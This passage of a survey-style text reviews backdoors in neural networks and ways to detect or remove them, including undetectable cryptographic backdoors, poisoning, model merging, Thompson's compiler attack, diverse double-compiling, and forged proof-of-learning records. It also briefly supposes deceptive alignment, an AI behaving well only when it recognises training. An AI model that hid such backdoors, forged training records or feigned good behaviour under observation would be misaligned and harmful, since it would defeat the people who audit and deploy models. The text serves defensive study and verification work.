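Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor without that second weakness. It applies to deep networks whose first layer, again random and frozen, compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, with $m < n$. The attacker draws this layer together with a secret vector $z$ so that the layer's outputs for $x$ and $x + z$ are almost the same for every input $x$. The later layers then can't separate the two inputs, however the developer trains them. In one demonstration, the network's internal representation of an ankle boot picture was much closer to that of a visibly altered copy than to that of another ankle boot picture.

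Even unlimited time hardly helps a detector here, because the tampered and honest procedures produce almost the same distribution of models. This is a stronger guarantee than the usual definition of undetectability, which allows for a detector that would succeed given enough time. For a layer that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the distance between the two distributions is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, and the attacker's advantage over outsiders grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, ignoring smaller factors in both formulas. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the distance is at most 0.1, so the best possible test would correctly identify which procedure produced a model at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

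This is possible because honest models contain such pairs of inputs too. The attacker secretly knows one of these pairs, which nobody else can find in a reasonable time. The theorem applies only to models with a random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor squeeze differences too much. Most image classifiers and language models have a trained first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

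Two other teams worked with more ordinary image classifiers. They started from the second white-box construction of 2022, in which the attacker draws each row of random weights from a slightly distorted distribution:

$$\text{honest: } g_j \sim \mathcal N(0, I), \qquad \text{tampered: } g_j \sim \mathcal N(0, I + \theta v v^{\top}).$$

The tampered weights vary slightly more along a secret direction $v$ that has only a few non-zero entries, and $\theta$ sets how much more. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, which is presumed hard because the planted clique problem is presumed hard. The planted clique problem is to detect a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a large random network.

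Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, added a distortion of this kind to the final layers of trained classifiers and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time across three types of network. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 at telling backdoored models from clean ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate in some cases but not reliably.

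The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same amount of added noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such noisy models don't occur naturally. Choudhary's team reply in effect that a detector shouldn't reject a noisy model that works properly and has no backdoor. That is reasonable for a platform that has to judge every upload fairly. A cautious developer can reject any model with unexplained noise in its last layers, even though some of them may be clean. If the original weights are public, subtracting them from the received model's weights would show the change.

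Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by strengthening a direction that the network has already learned for separating two classes. They then compute a faint pattern that pushes images along that direction. The attack worked on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer with almost no loss of accuracy. Pruning, added noise and three other defences stopped it only when they also made the model unusable. The team conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but have not proved it.

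Bogdanov and colleagues describe work on language models by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into a network's weights. No efficient search can find an input that triggers the resulting backdoor, but the weights can be distinguished from those of a clean model. Kalavasis and colleagues instead scramble the whole model with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this method far from practical, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated circuits.

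All of these guarantees assume that certain computational problems are hard. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would expose the Fourier backdoor, and one for planted cliques would expose the backdoors that rely on sparse PCA. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues still based their proof on the hardness of lattice problems, citing the scrutiny these received when governments and industry chose new encryption standards. The 2026 papers mainly extend the range of models that an attacker can tamper with undetectably.

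### Why poisoned data can't hide behind cryptography

In every construction so far, the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights. The proofs above don't apply to most of the backdoors in earlier sections, which came from ordinary training on poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved something close to the opposite for such backdoors.

Any backdoor contains a rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. When an attacker plants the backdoor through labelled examples alone, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, as a cryptographic rule would be, the attacker's training can't learn it either. Putting a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the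 key can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first test, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a single secret position was at least 512. Under the other, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Kaneko then tried three published attacks on ordinary text. The attacker fine-tuned a model to produce a fixed phrase on triggers, and the defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Accuracy in the table gives equal weight to triggers and other inputs, so guessing scores 50%.

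| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models memorised much of their training data, scoring 82% to 87% on it, but couldn't apply the rule to new lists. None of the five rules gave a backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

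The defender in these tests had 10,000 examples of triggers, which the company with the sign classifier does not have. In another test, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt, and the defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers in the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having true examples. The defender needed somewhat more data for three to eight strings and usually failed for ten. Kaneko's theorem is therefore most useful after an attack. A company that has logged enough malicious requests can learn the rule behind them and block triggers it has never seen, but the theorem doesn't help it notice the first malicious request.

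The theorem also excludes attackers who write the weights by hand, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did, or who choose training inputs using a secret key.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender may be able to recognise a backdoor's trigger when it arrives, even if nobody can tell that the model has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function $f$, and a referee draws a trigger $x^*$ at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker then supplies a second function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

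With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about

$$1 - c \cdot \mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of functions is, as the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane in two have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't do so for any four.

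The defender's winning strategy is to label random inputs with the suspect function, fit a new function to them, and compare the two functions' answers on the input in question. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 misses it about 82% of the time, and the new function is then trained only on untampered answers. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors. But the method works only if 200,000 examples are enough to learn the function. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so a large model needs more examples, and the larger sample would usually miss the backdoor only if it affected an extremely small share of inputs.

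Some families of functions allow a much faster check. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and outputs the value at the end of the branch it follows. If a backdoor affects only one input in a trillion, the trigger must lie at the end of a very long branch, in either the original tree or the tampered one. In a tree with 1,000 branches, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs go through 20 or more tests. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes through that many, without training anything.

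If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence against backdoors in functions as general as computer circuits of moderate size. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random, makes a copy with one answer reversed, and obfuscates both so thoroughly that nobody can tell which answer has changed. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, although trained networks may well be hard to decipher in a looser sense.

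The positive result assumes a random trigger, but real attackers choose their triggers. Christiano's team note that a free choice would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to plant. The negative result still holds, because an attacker who can choose a trigger can also choose it at random. The team are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only when it recognises signs of being in training. The trigger for that behaviour would not have been chosen at random, so they doubt that defences based on retraining would carry over.

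### Cleaning without looking

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. The defender works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs, which the attacker has had little opportunity to corrupt.

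Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line, $3x + 2$, and the attacker has made the model give a false answer at $x = 10$. The defender doesn't know this and never queries the model at 10, but instead queries it at two random inputs, say 4 and 6, and gets 14 and 20. The line through these points gives 32 at $x = 10$, which is correct. If the model's answer at one of the random inputs is also corrupted, the result will be wrong, so the defender repeats the procedure with other inputs and takes the median.

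With many input variables, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the suspicious input. The difficulty is choosing them so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. Otherwise an attacker could corrupt the region the defender is likely to draw from.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can test with a modest number of labelled examples. The correct answers must also follow a suitable pattern, which the defender usually has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for answers that are close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or what they call a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The inputs must also be spread evenly over a known range.

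For the third class, the defender obtains a whole new model. An algorithm queries the suspect model to find which combinations of input variables matter, and the defender then uses clean data to measure the effect of each combination. Every combination that matters has such a large effect that it shows up in any accurate model. The attacker therefore can't influence which combinations the algorithm finds, and the new model is essentially the same whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

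Cleaning is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. The basic linear method needs no labelled examples, whereas training a linear model from scratch needs at least about one per variable. However, the method magnifies small errors. In the example, errors of 0.1 in the answers for 4 and 6 can become an error of 0.5 at 10. In the general guarantee, the factor is 20 times the number of variables, so with 100 variables, the suspect model's typical error must be below 0.0005 to guarantee a cleaned answer within 1 of the target. A refined version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials, the factor rises steeply with the degree.

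No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers have no pattern, the answer for one input cannot be inferred from the answers for others, and cleaning the model takes no less work than training it again. Road signs have a pattern, but nobody has a formula that derives a photograph's label from the labels of other photographs chosen at random. Goldwasser's team name finding patterns that are common in real data as the main work ahead.

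Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to images. The defender adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, if the task is smooth enough. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger. For example, a bright yellow sticker on a sign would probably remain visible under any noise that left the sign readable. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for everything close to a chosen input, so that all the noisy copies get the wrong answer too.

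### Merging as a cleaner

*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes a method that works with ordinary models and makes no assumptions about the task. The developer downloads several other models from public sites and averages their weights with those of the suspect text model, without needing to know whether it has a backdoor. The other models may have backdoors too, as long as these follow different patterns, because averaging dilutes each one.

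This result differs from the attacks in which merging carries a backdoor into a new model because those attackers planned for merging. The attacks that *Here's a Free Lunch* cites as examples, which poison the training data or edit the weights, date from 2017 to 2021, before BadMerging and Merge Hijacking were published. In the main tests by Zhang's and Yuan's teams, merging cut the attack success rate of BadNets, an attack of the older kind, to 5% or less, while the rates for BadMerging in image models and Merge Hijacking in language models stayed above 90%. Merging is therefore good at removing backdoors from attackers who didn't expect it, but a developer can't tell whether an attacker did.

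Removing a backdoor by merging can also reduce accuracy. In Yuan's test on Llama 3 8B, the merge that removed the BadNets backdoor lowered the model's accuracy on its own task by nine points, while a clean model merged in its place lost only three.

An attacker can counter averaging by enlarging the planted change, which forces the developer to average in more models. In the invented stop-sign example from the section on averaging, the margin for "speed limit" starts at −4 and the attacker's fine-tuning adds 10. Averaging three models reduces that addition to about 3.3, so the margin stays below zero and the backdoor fails. If the attacker adds 20, the developer needs six models. If the attacker adds 40, the developer needs eleven, which lowers the suspect model's coefficient to about 0.09. Its useful skill needs a coefficient above 0.1, so averaging removes the skill too.

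The loss matters less if the other models were trained for the same task, since they have the skill too. But a developer who trusts those models could then leave out the suspect one.

Whether merging removes a backdoor also depends on which models are merged. Pawlak and colleagues found that similar backdoors in different models can strengthen each other, so it is important that the patterns differ, which a developer can't check without knowing the triggers. If two of the models come from an attacker who used MergeBackdoor, merging them to remove backdoors would activate one that neither model had shown before.

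### Subtracting a known backdoor

A developer who knows the trigger can subtract a backdoor vector from the model, which weakened the backdoors in Pawlak's image models. Computing the attacker's own vector requires a clean counterpart of the poisoned model. A developer without one could make a substitute vector by fine-tuning two copies of the base model, one on clean data and one on data with the same trigger and target label, and subtracting the clean copy's weights from the other's.

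The substitute doesn't have to match exactly, since backdoor vectors transfer well between similar backdoors, but a wrong guess about the target label would make it less effective. Subtracting the vector probably reduces accuracy only slightly, since adding one had little effect on it. Unlike merging, subtraction requires the developer to find the backdoor first.

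## How reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling verify software

The defences described so far examine or alter a finished model. People who receive ordinary software can also check that the program was built from the published source code. Two ways to do this are reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling, though how far they apply to neural networks is a separate question.

Source code is a program written in a language people can read, such as C. A compiler translates it into an executable, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run but hardly anyone can review. Security reviewers normally read the source and assume that the executable does what the source describes, so they miss changes that an attacker makes only to the executable.

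### A compiler that corrupts its own copies

An attacker's change to an executable disappears as soon as somebody recompiles the source. Paul Karger and Roger Schell suggested recompiling as a countermeasure in 1974, after evaluating the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code to the Pentagon so that staff there could recompile it.

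They also saw that an attacker could get around it by corrupting the compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the operating system. The Multics PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so a corrupted version could also recognise its own source and put the corruption into every new copy.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built such a compiler. His paper *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) first gives a harmless example of how a compiler can contain information that its source lacks. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. A programmer must once put the number 11 in the compiler's source and compile it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the existing compiler already translates `\v` correctly. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler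 that compiled it.

In his attack, Thompson added two pieces of code to the source of the C compiler. One detected the Unix login program and made it accept a password that Thompson knew, as well as the user's own. The other detected the source of the compiler and inserted both pieces again. Thompson compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler and then deleted both pieces from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another corrupted compiler.

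According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. Because of a bug, the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, though Thompson doesn't know whether they ever realised what they had found. He never released the compiler outside Bell Labs.

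Attackers have since used simpler versions of the idea. In 2015, attackers tricked developers into using a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the counterfeit copy had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

### What a reproducible build proves

A build is reproducible if it gives a bit-for-bit identical result whenever anyone reruns it on the same inputs. Let $c(s, X)$ stand for the executable that compiler $X$ makes from source $s$. Suppose a company publishes the source $s$ and an executable $e$, and names $X$ as its compiler. Other people can each compute $c(s, X)$ on their own machines and check whether

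$$e = c(s, X).$$

If a rebuilt executable differs from the company's by even one bit, either somebody changed the executable or the people rebuilding it used slightly different inputs. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to break into the company's machines and those of everyone who rebuilds the program. Wheeler recommends the check against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, in which malware on the build system inserted a backdoor during compilation. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the backdoor, but a rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different executable.

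Most software isn't reproducible unless its developers work to make it so. Many build tools write the current time or the name of the working folder into the executable. Others process files in whatever order the computer lists them. Anyone who wants to repeat a build also needs the exact version and settings of every tool. Wheeler and a colleague tried to regenerate the GCC compiler supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, and failed because the Fedora project had not recorded enough of this information.

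When an exact match isn't possible, a tester can check whether the differences are harmless ones, such as dates. Wheeler considers this check useful for deciding whether to install a package, but it gives weaker assurance than an exact match because somebody has to judge which differences are harmless.

Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a corrupted compiler, because everyone who rebuilds the program uses the same compiler $X$. If $X$ is corrupted in Thompson's way, they all get identical login programs with the same secret password. Rebuilding the compiler from its own source doesn't help, because a well-made corrupted compiler also reproduces itself exactly. (Thompson's would have failed this test, but only because of the extra byte.) A reproducible build therefore proves that $X$ makes this executable from the source, but not that $X$ translates the source faithfully.

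Compiling the source with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the two executables does not reveal tampering, because even untampered compilers almost always produce different instructions from the same source. Checking whether the two executables behave alike is not a general solution either, because no program can decide that in every case.

### Compiling twice

Henry Spencer suggested a way around this problem in an online post in 1998. Wheeler developed it, named it diverse double-compiling and gave the first public demonstration in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), which he first presented in 2005. The method is simplest to apply to a compiler that compiles itself. Let $A$ be the suspect executable, $s$ its published source and $T$ a second compiler that the tester has reason to trust.

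1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and check that the result is identical to $A$. This works like the control in an experiment, since a failure shows that the tester has the wrong source, settings or tools.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$. The result, $c(s, T)$, is called stage 1.
3. Compile $s$ again, this time with stage 1. The result, $c(s, c(s, T))$, is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with $A$, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will normally differ from $A$, because different compilers produced them. But if $A$ is honest, both are translations of the same source, so they should behave in the same way. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into two different executables, and both will print 4. A compiler is also a program with an output, which happens to be another executable. When $A$ and stage 1 both receive $s$ as their input, they must therefore produce the same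 file:

$$A = c(s, A) = c(s, \text{stage 1}) = \text{stage 2}.$$

Suppose $s$ contains the rule "to double a number, add it to itself", and the compiler itself has to double a number somewhere. $A$ was its own compiler, so it doubles by addition. $T$ translates doubling as multiplication by two, so stage 1 doubles its own numbers by multiplication. However, stage 1 still applies the rule in $s$ to whatever it compiles. When it compiles $s$, it translates doubling as addition, so stage 2 matches $A$.

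Now suppose that $A$ also contains Thompson's two pieces of code. They aren't in $s$, so an honest $T$ doesn't put them into stage 1, and stage 1 doesn't put them into stage 2. The comparison fails because $A$ contains code that stage 2 lacks. $A$ can't interfere because the tester doesn't run it in steps 2 and 3.

The trusted compiler can even produce code for another type of processor. Stage 1 would then run only on that processor, but it would still produce code for the processor that $s$ specifies.

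Many compilers are compiled by an older version or a different compiler rather than by themselves. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a doctoral dissertation, applies the method to these compilers too. The tester uses $T$ to compile the source of the parent, the compiler that supposedly produced $A$, and then uses the result to compile the source of $A$. This requires the source code of both the parent and $A$.

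### What the test assumes

The trusted compiler only has to translate one program correctly, so it can be slow, and can even contain bugs or backdoors, as long as they don't affect that translation. It must support every language feature the program's source code uses, including any unofficial extensions.

The compiler described by the source must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. If it chose at random between two equally good instructions, stage 2 could differ from $A$ even if nobody had tampered with $A$. GCC sometimes uses random numbers, but the user can fix the starting point of the random sequence. $T$ need not be deterministic, because the exact form of stage 1 doesn't matter.

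Everything else used in the test, including the computer that runs it and the program that compares the files, must also be free of the attack. A corrupted operating system could show the tester a clean copy of the compiler while running a corrupted one. Wheeler's remedy is to shut the computer down and read the file directly from its disk.

An attacker can try to get a corrupted compiler past the test by corrupting $T$ as well. $T$ would have to insert exactly the same code as $A$, because any other change would make the files differ. The attacker also has to do this without knowing which compiler the tester will pick, since the tester can choose $T$ after the attack, use a compiler that predates $A$, or write a private one. Repeating the test with several unrelated compilers makes the attack harder still.

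In experiments on software reliability, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. The two compilers used in diverse double-compiling might therefore share a fault. Wheeler replies that this is possible, but that the test is meant to find self-copying backdoors, which take deliberate and skilled work and are extremely unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. His reply is convincing for accidents, but whether the test detects a deliberate attack depends on whether one attacker could have reached both compilers.

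Even if the compiler $T$ is trustworthy, it may be too slow to use for everything or may lack features that people need. If people relied on $T$ alone, an attacker would have to corrupt only $T$.

### The proof

Wheeler proved the method correct in first-order logic, a formal language for stating assumptions and deriving conclusions. The program Prover9 found the proofs, and a second program, Ivy, checked every step. The main theorem is that if stage 2 equals $A$, then $A$ does exactly what its source specifies.

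$T$ translates the parent's source correctly, so stage 1 is a correct version of the parent. The parent's source describes a compiler that can translate $s$ correctly, so stage 2 corresponds to $s$. If $A$ is identical to stage 2, then $A$ also corresponds to $s$.

The test would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed it. A second theorem shows that stage 2 and $A$ will always match if nobody has tampered with anything, the compiler is deterministic and a few other conditions hold. A mismatch therefore means that at least one of these conditions is false, but not which one. For example, somebody could have added unused bytes to the end of $A$, which would make the test fail without changing what $A$ does.

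The proof's conclusion is as reliable as its assumptions, and nobody can fully prove the assumption that $T$ is free of the same attack. Wheeler compares a passed test to proof in a court of law, which becomes stronger as independent evidence accumulates.

### Four compilers

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. The first was tcc (the Tiny C Compiler), with GCC as the trusted compiler. At first the files didn't match, and after much work he traced this to two accidental faults. Because of a bug, tcc mistranslated one operation in its own source, so a copy compiled by tcc produced longer instructions than a copy compiled by GCC. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes of space without clearing the last two, which held leftover data. Once Wheeler worked around both faults, the files were identical.

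GCC had also compiled the first version of tcc in this experiment, so the test could not have found a backdoor that GCC had inserted into tcc. It still showed that the procedure works.

Wheeler tested diverse double-compiling on two small Lisp compilers written by Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one with a self-copying backdoor. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source code. Stage 2 matched the clean executable but not the corrupted one. The differences showed that the corrupted compiler was checking for a login program, which a clean compiler doesn't need to do.

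The fourth was the C compiler in GCC, which is far larger and widely used commercially. Wheeler chose a compiler from Intel as $T$, partly because a different organisation had developed it. Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile several newer versions of GCC, so he tested version 3.0.4. Again the files didn't match at first. GCC's build instructions were supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but they copied one library from the previous stage, so the finished program contained code generated by two compilers. After Wheeler corrected this, stage 2 was bit-for-bit identical to the GCC executable.

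He had built that executable himself for the experiment, since he couldn't regenerate Fedora's. He also didn't test the assembler and linker, which turn GCC's output into a finished program. The result shows that the method works on an industrial compiler, but not that other people's copies of GCC were clean.

### GNU Mes

The developers of GNU Mes later applied the method to their own software, which consists of a small C compiler and an interpreter for the language Scheme. Mes is a starting point for building the operating system GNU Guix from source, so a backdoor in Mes could spread to everything built from it.

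The developers rebuilt the Mes compiler on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian), each with a different major version of GCC, and later with tcc. All the results were identical. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of diverse double-compiling outside his own work.

Wheeler also points out that the check was less diverse than it appears. Three of the trusted compilers were versions of GCC, and the three systems shared many components, including the Linux kernel. If an attacker had corrupted an early version of GCC and the corruption had passed to all later versions, those three tests could have produced the same corrupted result. The test with tcc helps, but he found few details about it.

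### A match does not make the source safe

An executable that passes the test matches its source, but the source itself may be harmful. If the source openly contains an instruction to add a secret password to every login program, a correctly compiled executable will contain it too and will pass the test. Wheeler's example of something the test would typically miss is a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which added calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled, without clearly documenting this.

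These checks let reviewers read the source instead of the executable, which is far easier, though still not easy. Programmers have held contests to write C code that looks innocent but does something malicious, and in 2003 somebody tried to slip such code into the Linux kernel.

An attacker can also put a self-copying backdoor into the source of one version and delete it from the next. Suppose the source of version 2 of a compiler contains the backdoor, and its makers use version 2 to compile the clean source of version 3. Reviewers who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 won't see the backdoor, but the version 3 executable will contain it. Wheeler advises testing every release before anyone uses it to compile the next or, if that is impractical, testing at unpredictable intervals so that an attacker can't tell which versions will go untested.

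## What these checks can prove about inherited model parts

To apply reproducible builds to a neural network, someone has to decide what counts as its source code. The best candidates are the things that determine the weights: the training data, the training code, the settings (such as the learning rate) and the random seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices. The weights correspond to the executable, since they work but hardly anyone can read them. The training program, with the libraries and processors it runs on, takes the place of the compiler. A reproducible build would then mean that anyone could rerun

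$$\theta = \text{train}(\text{data},\ \text{code},\ \text{settings},\ \text{seed},\ \theta_0)$$

and get exactly the published weights $\theta$.

The last input, $\theta_0$, is the set of weights that training starts from. When a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model, these are somebody else's finished weights, so part of the "source" is already an executable. A check of the fine-tuning does not examine that part. Training is also not the only build step. Merging combines several sets of weights into one, and a deep-learning compiler later turns the network into instructions for a particular chip. The comparison with software works much better for some of these steps than for others.

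### Rebuilding a merge

Merging is the easiest step to check, because it is only arithmetic on files. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) introduced the mergekit toolkit, which runs on ordinary processors with limited memory as well as on GPUs. The user lists the parent models, the merge method and the coefficients in a short configuration file, then runs one command. Anyone with the same configuration file and parent models can repeat the merge and compare the result with the original merged file.

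An exact match needs a precise recipe. The owner of a parent model can replace its files at any time, so the recipe has to identify the exact version, preferably by its hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The recipe should also specify the version of the merging software and the number format. DARE deletes entries at random, so a recipe that uses it also needs a seed. Merge Crew, a group that shares merging resources on Hugging Face, added one to its example recipe. Even a seed may not be enough, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each draw different random numbers from the same seed (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*).

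Plain averaging has fewer ways to go wrong because the software adds only a few numbers for each weight and can add them in a fixed order. If two copies still differ slightly, the tester has to judge whether rounding explains the difference.

If the publisher names the parents but not the coefficients, a tester can often calculate the coefficients. In a weighted sum of three task vectors, each weight of the merged model gives one equation with the same three unknowns, so a model with 7 billion weights gives 7 billion equations. Apart from rounding error, any difference between the merged model and the best fit came from somewhere other than the named parents. This method doesn't work for TIES or DARE, which edit the task vectors before adding them.

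A successful rebuild proves that the published file is the merge of those parents and that nobody altered it afterwards, but it proves nothing about the parents themselves. Rerunning the merge of a MergeBackdoor pair would produce a bit-for-bit copy of the backdoored model, and rerunning a tokenizer transplant would also recreate a planted vocabulary entry.

### Why training rarely repeats exactly

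Computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so they round the result of nearly every calculation. The order in which they add numbers can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

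A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the partial results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that different types of GPU have different numbers of computing units and different memory caches, so they divide the work differently and finish the pieces in a different order. Donaghy and colleagues give other reasons that results can differ. Some programs multiply and add in a single instruction, which rounds once, while others round after each operation. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. In a large cluster, changing the number of GPUs usually changes the order in which the training program reads the data.

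Each difference is tiny, but the next training step starts from slightly different weights, so the differences grow. When Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and seed, the weights kept drifting apart. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it makes a run repeatable only on the same kind of machine.

### Proof-of-learning and its critics

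If nobody can repeat a training run exactly, a verifier can accept an approximate match. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and records the data and settings for each step. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next $k$ steps and accepts the result $W'_{t+k}$ if

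$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta ,$$

where $W_{t+k}$ is the trainer's next saved set, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\delta$ allows for differences between machines. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest few updates from each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged record will contain unusually large jumps.

Forgers can exploit both the tolerance and the shortcut. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described the first forgeries that needed little computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that these worked only if the forger could choose how often the trainer saves weights, which the verifier decides. They then built forgeries that work without that control.

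In one of them, the forger draws a straight line from some starting weights to the finished model and submits points along the line as the saved weights. The forger also declares a learning rate close to zero, so the verifier's repeated steps hardly move the weights and always end within $\delta$ of the next point. This forgery passed even when the verifier checked every update, and it required no training. In another, the forger makes a few large, genuine updates for the verifier to select and fakes the rest.

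A supplier could use the same trick to hide a backdoor by training on poisoned data and then submitting a forged record of clean training that ends in the poisoned weights. Fang and colleagues report that scaling the tolerance to the size of each update stops all known attacks, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both resistance to forgery and scaling to very large models as unsolved.

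*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests the claimed data more directly. A model does unusually well on examples from the most recent stretch of its training, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the trainer's record is true, each saved set of weights should therefore fit the data listed just before it particularly well. The verifier can test this on 1% of the data without retraining the model. The protocol also derives the random seed for the data order from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing a single example would change the order of all the others.

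These tests use as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original training. On a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they exposed records made by splicing two training runs together or filling gaps with interpolated weights. They can't reveal examples that the trainer left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't have those examples to test. Repeating a suspicious stretch of training did reveal additions when 5% of extra data came from a different source. However, Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect planted backdoors, which may need only a few examples among millions.

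### Replaying training bit for bit

An exact match would remove the tolerance that forgers exploit. Srivastava and colleagues achieved an exact match across three types of GPU. Their trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each layer, which usually erases the differences between machines. Rounding doesn't erase them when two results fall on either side of a rounding cutoff. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies those decisions.

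With this method, the trainer and the auditor got identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed record of rounding decisions was about 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50, although the auditor needed only 20 to 25 of those decisions in a typical step.

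If the final weights don't match, the trainer and auditor compare hashes of the weights saved halfway through training. They then repeat this within whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 saved sets, ten comparisons find the first disputed stretch. A judge has to rerun only that stretch, but the auditor still has to repeat the whole run. A dishonest trainer could choose rounding directions to its advantage, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that it could choose only among models that honest training might have produced, so it couldn't insert a backdoor of its choice. They leave a full analysis to future work.

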